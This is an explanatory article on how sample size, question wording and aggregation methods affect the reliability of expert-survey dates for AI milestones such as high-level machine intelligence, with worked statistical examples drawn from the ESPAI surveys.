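# Sample size and the reliability of expert-survey dates for AI milestones

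## What the surveys ask and how a date is computed

Expert-survey dates for artificial intelligence (AI) milestones are estimates of when AI systems will first be able to do a stated task, from folding laundry to outperforming people at all work. Survey teams compute these dates from the guesses that a sample of AI researchers enter in a web form. Newspapers and policy reports then tend to quote a single year, as in "a 50% chance by 2047". The reliability of that year depends on how many researchers answered, how the question was worded and how their answers were combined into one date.

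The main source of these dates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also by AI Impacts, lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024.

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, without selecting for forecasting skill or interest in the far future. In 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences; in 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found 20,066 email addresses that year, of which 18,459 worked, and that 15% of the people behind them answered at least one question. The team offered each of them $50. The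 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the wording was vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about risk.

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses for the latest round, which went out in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. The survey team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. All these figures describe authors at the chosen venues, a narrower group than "AI experts". The article also relays the survey team's warning that researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

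### What counts as reaching a milestone

A milestone is an achievement that the survey describes and respondents try to date. Most ESPAI milestones are narrow. The 2023 round had 39 tasks, including winning the Putnam mathematics competition, writing a best-selling novel and assembling LEGO from instructions. A task counts as reached when it is feasible, which the questionnaire defines as the point where "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. The round also included four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

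Quoted dates nearly always belong to one of two much broader milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, gives the wording of both. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. In both cases, respondents are asked to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both questions also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

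The survey question about full automation of labor (FAOL) excludes deployment, a detail that summaries can easily miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on the state of AI forecasting, describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. As the question is worded, however, the milestone could be reached while every job still had a human in it, as long as the machines could be built.

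Respondents have dated the two milestones decades apart in every round so far, although as defined they are nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Respondents reach the FAOL question after dating the four occupations, and after naming and dating another that they expect to be among the last automated.

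### From one answer to a published date

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single year, using one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent sees three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fills in how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent sees three spans of time (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI; 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL) and fills in the probability that the milestone falls within each. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of the respondents to each framing and keeps them in it throughout the survey to avoid confusion. Respondents are not expected to do research first. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) warned that many of the questions were very uncertain and asked for "your current best guesses".

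A hypothetical respondent, Anna, takes the survey in 2023, gets the fixed-probabilities framing, and answers the HLMI question with 5, 20 and 50 years. She therefore gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073.

On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, Anna's answers are three points on a rising line. This line is her cumulative curve, and it shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. It can only rise or stay level, since a milestone once reached stays reached. Reading from a probability across to a year gives a quantile, the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. Anna's 10% quantile is 2028, and her 50% quantile, also called the median, is 2043. With dates it is simpler to say her 10% date, 50% date and 90% date.

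Ben, also invented, gets the fixed-years framing. He puts the chance of HLMI at 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. His 50% date is therefore 2063. (Neither of them is eccentric. Their numbers are the median answers to each of the six HLMI questions in 2023, as tabulated by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of that round.)

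Anna and Ben answered in different forms. She gave years for 10%, 50% and 90%; he gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2063, and has no 90% date. Mainly for this reason, the analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points. They can then look up Anna's probability for 2033 or Ben's year for 90%, though neither gave one. Fitting also helps in comparing rounds, because "within 10 years" refers to a different calendar year each time the survey runs. However, it requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. Adamczewski points out that respondents only typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curve that went into the results under their name. ESPAI's analysts have used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable settings, which in general can pass close to three points but not exactly through them. Other choices are possible and change the result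 somewhat.

The analysts then combine the individual curves into a pooled curve by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year. In 2043, Anna's curve is at about 50% and Ben's at about 30%, so if they were the only respondents, the pooled curve would be at 40%. By around 2050, Anna's curve is a little above 60% and Ben's a little below 40%, and the average reaches 50%. The headline would be "experts see a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050", although neither expert named that year.

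The published dates are computed in the same way, from 1,714 curves for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023. The table shows when the pooled curve reached 50% in each round. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents to the survey | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
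| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Even the same survey round can be reported with slightly different dates. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives an HLMI date of 2059, 37 years after the survey and one year earlier than the date in the journal paper.

People often call a date like 2047 "the median", as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does. It is the median of the pooled curve, but the word suggests the median of the respondents' own 50% dates, which is calculated differently. Some surveys do report the second kind. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives 2040 to 2050 as the median of its respondents' estimates for a one in two chance of high-level machine intelligence. The two methods can give different dates for the same survey. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, the median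 answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which would mean 2116. The pooled curve, which also uses the fixed-years answers, reached 50% in 2136.

### Three kinds of spread

A date from a survey can be uncertain in three separate senses, and a graph of the results may show any of them as a range around a line.

One is the respondent's own uncertainty about the year. Anna's 10% and 90% dates are 45 years apart, and that gap would exist even if nobody else had a view.

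Respondents also disagree with each other. Among those who got the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023, the median 50% date was 20 years away, but the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, according to Adamczewski's table. For FAOL, the same range was 20 to 200 years.

The third is sampling error. Only some authors answered, and a different random draw from the same authors would have produced a somewhat different pooled curve. This is uncertainty in the summary, and it has little to do with how unsure Anna is.

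The pooled curve blends the first two, each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. If ten people all give Anna's answers, their pooled curve is the same as hers, with a 10% date of 2028, a 50% date of 2043 and a 90% date of 2073. A second panel could have ten people who each feel certain of one exact year, and whose years are 2028, 2031, 2034, 2038, 2043, 2049, 2055, 2063, 2073 and 2100. Each person adds 10 percentage points to the pooled curve in their chosen year, so this curve also reaches 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. A reader who has only the pooled curve could not tell whether it came from the panel whose members were all unsure or the one whose members disagreed. The real HLMI curve for 2023 passes 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, and that 79-year gap reflects both individual uncertainty and disagreement.

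For this reason it helps to also show the individual curves. Grace and colleagues draw a random selection of them behind the pooled one. Adamczewski prefers to shade the region that holds the middle half of respondents, which is large. In his version of the 2023 results, which merges HLMI and FAOL, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

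In 2023 the pooled curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027, which means that the probabilities respondents assigned to HLMI by that year averaged 10%. Many of them may have given it a small chance, or a few may have given it a large one. The year by which one researcher in ten expects HLMI is a different measure. It is the tenth percentile of respondents' 50% dates, the year by which a tenth of them put the chance at even or better. The same two panels show how the measures can differ. In the panel of people who are certain, both dates are 2028. In the panel of Annas, the 10% date is also 2028, but the tenth percentile of the 50% dates is 2043, because nobody there has an earlier 50% date.

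Grace and colleagues' graph of their pooled curves also has a band around each curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows only sampling error, not the other two spreads. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true population figure in 95% of repeated samples. Here, that figure is the curve that would result if everyone who had published at those venues had answered. The band therefore does not contain 95% of the respondents, nor does it have a 95% chance of containing the year in which HLMI arrives. It is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because the later survey had more respondents, which made the estimate of the average view more precise. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption against taking the narrower band as a sign that opinions had converged. With a hundred times as many respondents, the band would be far narrower still,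 even if they disagreed just as much.

A date with a narrow band can also be badly wrong. If every author at the six venues had replied in 2023, there would be no sampling error, and the pooled curve would show exactly how this population answers the question. The answer could still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove an error that most respondents share, however many of them there are. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and AI Impacts asks readers in its FAQ to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the survey's dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL cannot both be right, and more respondents would only have made each date more precise.

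## How many people answer each question

A survey's date for a milestone depends on n, the number of people who answered that question, but reports usually give the number who took the survey. In ESPAI, n is often less than a tenth of that total. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, but only about 250 of them gave a date for any given narrow task, such as folding laundry.

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six venues, had working email addresses for 18,459 of them and got 2,778 replies. Each respondent estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks. That would make 285 estimates per task, but the team ended up with around 250. About half of these came from each framing, so a figure for one task under one framing rests on roughly 125 people.

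Reminders and payment can raise the response rate substantially. In 2022, AI Impacts tested invitations with different logos and got replies from 8 to 9% of recipients whichever logo it used. Repeated reminders brought the rate to about 17%. In a 2023 pilot, the team offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team made the offer to everyone. It also sent most recipients four reminders in the nine days before the survey closed, and 15% of recipients replied. That rate is not low for a mailing of this size. Grace and colleagues cite Michael Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%, but Hamilton expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

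The table gives the counts for each round. An asterisk marks an estimate.

| Round | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate | Answers per task | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | under 2,350* | 352 | above 15% | about 40* | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | about 4,300* | 738 | about 17% | about 80* | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | about 250 | 1,714 | 774 |
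| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | about 140* | about 970* | about 440* |

The HLMI and FAOL counts for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2016 counts include answers that the team would now discard as invalid. The estimated number of invitations is the number of respondents divided by the response rate. For 2016, AI Impacts describes that rate only as somewhat higher than in 2023. The other estimates assume that the team divided its respondents in the same proportions as in 2023, with 32 tasks rather than 39 in the first two rounds. The 2024 response rate comes from Portfolio and counts all 2,052 people who replied, including those the team later removed.

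The early rounds had the fewest answers per question. The FAOL date from the 2016 round is based on 97 answers, and a typical task in that round had perhaps 40, or 20 in each framing. The number of answers also varies by chance from task to task, unless the survey software balances it. With 352 respondents, purely random assignment could easily give one task fewer than 30 answers and another 50. In 2023, it would give most tasks between 220 and 280.

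The survey team deliberately collected more answers on HLMI than on FAOL. In each of the first three rounds, the two counts add up to roughly the number of respondents (slightly more in 2016, because of the invalid answers), and about 70% of the answers are on HLMI, as one would expect if the team asked each person only one of the two questions and assigned more people to HLMI. FAOL has therefore had fewer than half as many answers as HLMI in every round with published counts for both.

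### Why the team assigns questions at random

Each task requires three numbers, so a respondent would have to fill in 117 numbers to date all 39 tasks, but only 12 to date four. The whole survey takes about 15 minutes and covers much more than dates, including the causes of AI progress and the risks of advanced systems. AI Impacts therefore put most questions to random subsets of between 5% and 50% of respondents.

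The number of respondents varies by question. Grace and colleagues say they considered each question's importance and how much it would benefit from a larger sample. In 2023, they asked all respondents whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, and 2,704 answered. The question about the date of HLMI also had an unusually large number of answers, at 1,714. About 300 people said whether they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do most research speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The questions about tasks received about 250 answers each, some of the lowest numbers in the survey, even though they account for most of its dates.

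None of this biases the answers, because a random draw gives every respondent the same chance of getting a question, whatever they think. Suppose a quarter of the 2,778 respondents expect machines to fold laundry within five years. If the software picks 250 respondents at random, usually between 50 and 75 of them will hold this view, so the survey might report 20% or 30% instead of 25%. The result is about as likely to be too high as too low.

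Splitting the tasks among respondents makes each date less precise. If every respondent had dated every task, each date would have had about eleven times as many answers and a sampling error about a third as large, because sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Random assignment also can't correct a bias in the sample as a whole. If the people who took the survey differ from the authors who ignored the invitation, each group of 250 will on average differ from them in the same way.

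Giving each person only four tasks also makes it harder to compare tasks. If the software draws each person's four tasks independently, only about 22 of the 2,778 respondents will have dated any given pair. When the survey's date for one task is three years before its date for another, the two dates come from almost entirely different people, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the groups.

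In return, the team can cover many more topics and test how much the wording matters. It asks all its questions about dates in two framings, and in 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing. If respondents had chosen their own framing, the difference might have come from the kind of people who chose each one. Random assignment to groups of several hundred people makes that explanation very unlikely, which leaves the form of the question as the cause. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that the gap of almost 70 years between HLMI and FAOL arose because optimists got one question and sceptics got the other.

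Splitting a question into versions also makes n look small to someone who reads only one of the results. In 2023, 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of three versions of a question about the risk from AI. Of these, 655 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, within the next 100 years. Another 1,321 answered a version without the time limit, and 661 answered one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. AI Impacts suspects that figures like the 655, which is less than a quarter of respondents, gave some readers the impression that most people had refused to answer. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents answered one of the three versions.

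### Skipped questions, drop-out and discarded answers

Some answers are missing because respondents skip a question or close the survey before reaching it. These gaps may be more harmful than the ones planned through random assignment, because whether people leave a question blank may depend on what they think. For example, someone who believes that no machine will ever do a surgeon's job might see no sensible way to answer a question that asks what year one will.

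Few respondents skipped questions in 2023. AI Impacts reports that an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they do not count as respondents. The most-skipped question, which 90% answered, was how many years it would take until the occupation of AI researcher could be automated.

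Skipped questions can shift the median only so far. Suppose that 100 people see the question about AI researchers and 10 skip it, and that all 10 would have given later dates than anyone who answered. The median of the full hundred then lies about 56% of the way up the 90 recorded answers, instead of halfway. If all 10 would have given earlier dates, it lies about 44% of the way up. The true median must lie between those two points. AI Impacts uses the same argument for the extinction questions. Even if the least worried 5% of respondents had dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the median probability would still have been 5%.

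Researchers disagree so much that moving a median date from the 44th to the 56th percentile of the answers could change it by several years. That range assumes the extreme case, in which everyone who skipped was on the same side. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of bias from skipping on some of the questions and found none that would change the results much.

The same calculation would be useless for the answers that are missing by design. About 90% of respondents in 2023 never dated a given task. If they had all chosen to avoid it, the other 10% would put no limit on the median of the whole group, because the 90% could all have had later dates in mind, or earlier ones. The 250 answers are informative only because the people who gave them were selected at random. The reliability of a date therefore depends less on how many answers are missing than on why they are missing.

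Data cleaning removes some answers. In 2023, 196 participants gave at least one answer in which the probability of reaching a milestone fell over time. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and deleted them. They also deleted text in number fields unless its meaning was clear, and converted calendar years to numbers of years, so that "2033" became 10.

Some people typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. Discarding these answers would have skewed the results towards early dates, because the people who gave them hold the most sceptical view possible. The team instead recorded the answers as 100,000,000 years, and the exact value made no difference to the results.

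### When respondents choose their own questions

Some surveys let respondents choose which questions to answer instead of assigning them. AI Digest's 2025 survey, for instance, had 421 respondents and made every question optional. In these surveys, n also varies between questions, but because it depends on who chose to answer, a small n can be a sign of bias as well as low precision.

Imagine a survey with 400 respondents, of whom 100 work on robotics. All the roboticists think a machine will be able to fold laundry in 5 years, and everyone else thinks it will take 15. The question is optional, and 80 roboticists and 40 others answer it. The median of these 120 answers is 5 years, although three-quarters of all respondents would have said 15. If the survey team had instead asked 120 respondents chosen at random, the sample size would have been the same, but only about 30 would have been roboticists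 and the median would have been 15 years.

More respondents would not help. If 800 people were asked and behaved in the same way, 160 roboticists and 80 others would answer. The median would still be 5 years, but its confidence interval would be narrower.

One could object that 5 years is the better answer. Roboticists presumably know more about folding laundry than people who work on language models, and an optional question lets respondents skip subjects they know nothing about. ESPAI assigns questions at random, so it asks people to predict dates for tasks far from their own field. Some self-selection might be an advantage if the aim is an accurate forecast rather than a summary of what researchers think.

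But people also choose questions for reasons other than knowledge. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for human extinction or something similar. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues point out, about a similar comparison, that more thought presumably improves a prediction, but that people may also think about a subject because it worries them. An optional question on extinction would probably attract more people who had thought a lot about the subject, and its result would be higher than if people were assigned the question at random. We can't tell from the number of answers whether the increase comes from knowledge or from worry.

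Differences of this kind also affect dates. In 2023, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If they were also more willing to answer an optional question about HLMI, the survey's date would be earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

Analysts can partly check for this if nearly everyone answers one question, such as the one on HLMI. They can then compare the HLMI dates of people who also answered the laundry question with the dates of people who skipped it. A large difference would suggest that the laundry date comes from an unusually optimistic or pessimistic group. A small difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the two groups may agree about HLMI and still disagree about laundry, as one would expect if some of them are roboticists.

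## Sampling error in a quantile

The likely size of a date's sampling error depends on how many people answered and how their answers are spread around that date. Analysts can estimate it from a single survey.

This section starts with the raw answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions in the fixed-probabilities framing, before any curve is fitted to them. Adamczewski tabulates these answers in years from 2023.

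| Milestone | Chance of reaching it | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| FAOL | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave probabilities instead.

| Milestone | Years from 2023 | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers | Mean answer |
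|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI | 20 | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| FAOL | 10 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL | 20 | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL | 50 | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

The first table leaves out the means because a few extreme answers make them useless as summaries. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Four "never" answers among the 875 responses in this framing would be enough to produce that mean, because the team recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years. The median would be the same if those four people had answered 200 years instead. Quantiles therefore summarize answers in years better than means do, and they have their own formula for sampling error.

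### The standard error of a median

A standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. More exactly, it is the standard deviation of the result over many repeated samples. For a quantile in a large sample, it is approximately

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ f

Here p is the share of the population below the quantile (0.5 for the median), n is the number of answers, and f is the density of answers at the quantile, measured as the share of respondents per year.

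The square root is the typical sampling error in a share. Suppose half of all the authors would give a 50% date for HLMI within 20 years. In a random sample of 250, the share will typically differ from half by √(0.5 × 0.5/250), or about 3.2 percentage points.

Dividing by f converts those percentage points into years. If 2.1% of respondents have their 50% date in each year around the median, an error of 3.2 points corresponds to about 1.5 years. If only 1% did, the same error would correspond to 3.2 years, so the median is less precise when fewer answers lie close to it.

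The survey doesn't report f, so estimating it requires assuming a distribution for the answers. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer is 20 years, the 15th percentile is 7 and the 85th is 50. The answers are lopsided in years but much closer to symmetrical as ratios, since 7 is about a third of 20 and 50 is two and a half times 20. This suggests treating the logarithm of the number of years as normally distributed. In a normal distribution, the 15th and 85th percentiles lie 1.04 standard deviations from the median, so the lower one implies a standard deviation of 1.01 in log-years and the upper one 0.88. A reasonable compromise is 0.95. This puts the 15th percentile at 7.5 years and the 85th at 53, close to the survey's 7 and 50, and gives the 2.1% per year used above for f at the median.

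A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Because the standard error here is in log-years, the interval in years runs from the estimate divided by a factor to the estimate multiplied by it. For the median, the factor is exp(1.96 × 1.19/√n), where 1.19 is 0.5 divided by 0.42, the density at the median in log-years. The table gives the intervals, in years from 2023, for the median and for the 10th and 90th percentiles of respondents, which are about 6 and 68 years under the assumed distribution. All of these figures depend on the assumed standard deviation of 0.95.

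| n | 10th percentile of respondents | Median respondent | 90th percentile of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.1 to 11 | 12.5 to 32 | 36 to 128 |
| 125 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 16 to 25 | 51 to 90 |
| 250 | 4.8 to 7.2 | 17 to 23 | 55 to 83 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 to 6.5 | 18.6 to 21.5 | 61 to 75 |

With 25 answers, the median could plausibly be anywhere from 2035 to 2055. With 250, the interval narrows to 2040 to 2046. The 875 actual answers in this framing give an interval of about 18.5 to 21.6 years, or 2041 to 2045. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many answers.

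The same calculation for FAOL gives much wider intervals. The percentiles of 20, 70 and 200 years imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-years, slightly more than for HLMI. With 250 answers, the interval would run from 59 to 83 years, a width of 24 years compared with 6 for HLMI. Most of the difference comes from the median being 70 years away instead of 20, because a given error in log-years is a fixed percentage of the median.

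The size of the population barely affects the standard error. For a random sample of 250, the standard error would be less than 1% larger if the population were ten million authors instead of the roughly 21,800 on the team's list.

### Why early and late views are harder to pin down

The most sceptical tenth of researchers put an even chance of HLMI more than about 68 years away. That cutoff is the 90th percentile of respondents, which is different from a 90% date.

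In the assumed distribution, the standard error in log-years is about 36% larger at the 90th percentile than at the median. The numerator of the formula is smaller at the 90th percentile, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and its square root from 0.5 to 0.3. But the density in log-years, which is in the denominator, falls further, to 44% of its value at the median. The same is true at the 10th percentile.

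With 250 answers, the interval is under 3 years wide for the 10th percentile, 6 years for the median and 27 years for the 90th percentile. A claim about when the most sceptical researchers expect HLMI is therefore much less precise than one about the median researcher, even though both come from the same sample.

### An interval from ranked answers

The formula needs a density, which has to be assumed or estimated, and it is accurate only when n is large. Another method, which needs neither a density nor a large n, sorts the answers from earliest to latest and uses two of them as the ends of the interval.

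Suppose 25 randomly chosen respondents each give a 50% date for HLMI. By definition, half the population has a 50% date before the true median, so each answer has an even chance of falling before it. The true median can be earlier than the 8th-earliest answer only if at most 7 of the 25 answers fall before it. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of this is 2.2%. By symmetry, there is also a 2.2% chance that the true median is later than the 18th answer. The range from the 8th answer to the 18th therefore contains the true median about 96% of the time.

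The coverage is about 96% whatever the shape of the distribution, even if the answers are lopsided or some respondents typed "never". Ties can only raise it. In the assumed distribution for HLMI, the 8th and 18th of 25 answers would typically be around 12 and 32 years, almost the same as the interval from the formula. With 250 answers, the corresponding ranks are the 110th and the 141st.

The method needs at least six answers to produce a 95% interval. The widest interval it can give runs from the smallest answer to the largest, and this misses the true median when all the answers fall on the same side of it. With five answers, the chance of that is 1 in 16, the same as getting all heads or all tails in five coin tosses, so the interval covers the median about 94% of the time. With six answers, it covers the median about 97% of the time.

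Ten answers allow a very wide interval for the median. An interval from the 3rd-lowest answer to the 8th covers the median only 89% of the time, so it has to run from the 2nd to the 9th, which raises the coverage to 98% but excludes just the lowest and highest answers. For HLMI, the endpoints would typically be about 8 and 47 years.

Estimating more extreme quantiles requires more respondents. Each respondent has a 90% chance of falling below the true 90th percentile, so in a sample of ten there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that all of them do, and the 90th percentile is later than every answer in the survey. With five respondents, the chance is 59%. It first falls below 5% at n = 29. With fewer than 29 answers, even the range from the smallest to the largest can't bracket the 90th percentile with 95% confidence. The interval of 36 to 128 years for n = 25 in the table above is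 more precise than such a sample can justify, because it relies on the assumed curve in a region where there may be no answers.

With a panel of 15 experts, the range from the 4th-earliest answer to the 12th is a fairly reliable interval for the median. The panel gives little information about how late a date the most sceptical tenth of such experts would choose, because that estimate is based on only one or two people. A report should not present it beside the median as if the two were equally reliable.

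### The error in a date on a pooled curve

ESPAI's headline dates come from the pooled curve, not from the median of respondents' dates, so their sampling error needs a different formula:

standard error of the date = (s/√n) ÷ slope

Here s is the standard deviation of respondents' probabilities at the year in question, and the slope is how many percentage points the pooled curve rises per year at that point.

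A sample's average probability for 2047 typically differs from the population's by about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of individual respondents' probabilities for that year and n is the number of respondents. The flatter the pooled curve, the larger the error in the date that results from a given error in probability. If the curve is 2 points too low in 2047 and rises by 1 point a year, it will reach 50% two years late. If it rises by only a quarter of a point a year, it will reach 50% eight years late.

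The mean answers in the fixed-years framing show the effect. For HLMI, the mean probability rises from 34.7% at 20 years to 54.6% at 40, or about 1 point a year. For FAOL, it rises from 12.3% at 20 years to 24.7% at 50, or 0.41 points a year. This example assumes that s is 35 points for both, which is plausible for HLMI at 40 years, where the middle 70% of answers run from 10% to 95%, and probably a little high for FAOL. With 250 answers to each question, the mean probability would have a 95% interval of 4.3 points either way. That makes the date uncertain by 4.4 years in each direction for HLMI and 10.5 years for FAOL. The difference is due entirely to FAOL's flatter curve, since the sample size and s are the same for both.

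The 50% date for FAOL is less reliable, because the fixed-years respondents were never asked about a year that late. Their mean probability was only 24.7% for the longest span they were asked about. To find where the pooled curve crosses 50%, the analysts have to extend these respondents' fitted curves well beyond their last answer.

Adamczewski's figures for the published pooled curves allow a rough estimate of the error in the real dates. The HLMI curve climbs from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It rises by an average of 1.9 points a year before the 50% date and 0.5 points a year after it, so 1 point a year is a fair assumption for the slope at that date. With s at 35 points and 1,714 answers, the 95% interval is about 1.7 years either way, or roughly 2045 to 2049. The assumption about s hardly matters. With a mean of 50%, s can't exceed 50 points, which would require half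 the respondents to answer 0% and half to answer 100%, and even then the interval would be only 2.4 years either way.

For FAOL, his recalculation puts the three dates at 2051, 2110 and 2843 (the published middle date is 2116). The curve rises by an average of 0.5 points a year before the 50% date and 0.04 after it. The slope of 0.25 at the date itself is again an assumption, and a less certain one. Respondents also disagree more. Adamczewski's histogram of their probabilities for 2100 has large clusters near 0% and 100%, so s must be close to its maximum, say 45 points. With 774 answers, this gives an interval of about 13 years either way. The true interval probably extends further on the late side, where the curve flattens.

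Later points on the FAOL curve are barely defined. Lowering the curve by 2 percentage points around its 80% date of 2843 would delay that date by about 50 years or more.

The same approach gives rough intervals for the other rounds. If about 970 people answered on HLMI in 2024 and 440 on FAOL, as estimated above, and the curves were as steep as in 2023, the interval around that round's date would be about 2 years either way for HLMI and 17 years either way for FAOL. In 2016, FAOL had at most 97 usable answers, and the interval around its date of 2136 would be at least 36 years either way.

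### The bootstrap

The formulas above require a density, a slope or a standard deviation. Bootstrapping instead estimates sampling error computationally, by treating the respondents as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from them.

For a task with 250 respondents, the analyst would draw 250 people at random from that group, with replacement, and keep all three of each person's answers. Some people will appear two or three times, and about 37% won't appear at all. The analyst then fits the curves, averages them and notes the 50% date. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the dates form the confidence interval. The analyst doesn't need to know the slope of the pooled curve, because a flat curve produces widely scattered dates.

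This works well for the pooled curves of large surveys. It is less reliable in three situations that are common in surveys about AI.

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few answers. A sample of five people usually includes less variety than the population, and redrawing from those five can't bring in a view that none of them holds. Running more redraws doesn't help, since they all reuse the same five people. For the average of five normally distributed answers, a simple bootstrap interval is about 37% shorter than it should be. The shortfall is about 7% with 25 answers and negligible with 250.

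Bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extreme quantiles when the sample is small. The bootstrap redraws from the original answers, so its interval for the 90th percentile cannot extend past the latest answer. With ten respondents, the true 90th percentile is later than every answer 35% of the time, so an interval labelled 95% contains it at most 65% of the time.

The third difficulty is that people like round numbers. Apart from a 2 and a 7, every entry in the table of raw answers in years is a number such as 5, 20, 50 or 100. Suppose that 42% of 250 respondents give a 50% date less than 20 years away, 16% type exactly 20, and 42% type something larger. The median will be exactly 20 in about 99% of redraws, so the bootstrap interval will run from 20 to 20. That interval fairly describes what people type, but most of those who typed 20 presumably meant "about 20", so it doesn't show that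 the survey measured the median researcher's view without error.

Small changes in the heaps can also widen the interval. If 35% of respondents answer less than 20 years, 16% exactly 20, and the rest 30 or more, the median is still 20. But only 51% of answers are at 20 or below, so in more than a third of redraws that share drops under half and the median jumps to 30. The interval therefore runs from 20 to 30. The standard-error formula for the median is just as sensitive, because it depends on the density of answers at the median, which is very high at 20 and zero just beside it. Intervals from ranked answers keep their stated coverage for the numbers people type, but they also jump between round numbers.

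Heaping affects pooled curves much less. If one more person answers 20 years instead of 25, the average probability in any given year changes only slightly, so the 50% date moves smoothly from one redraw to the next.

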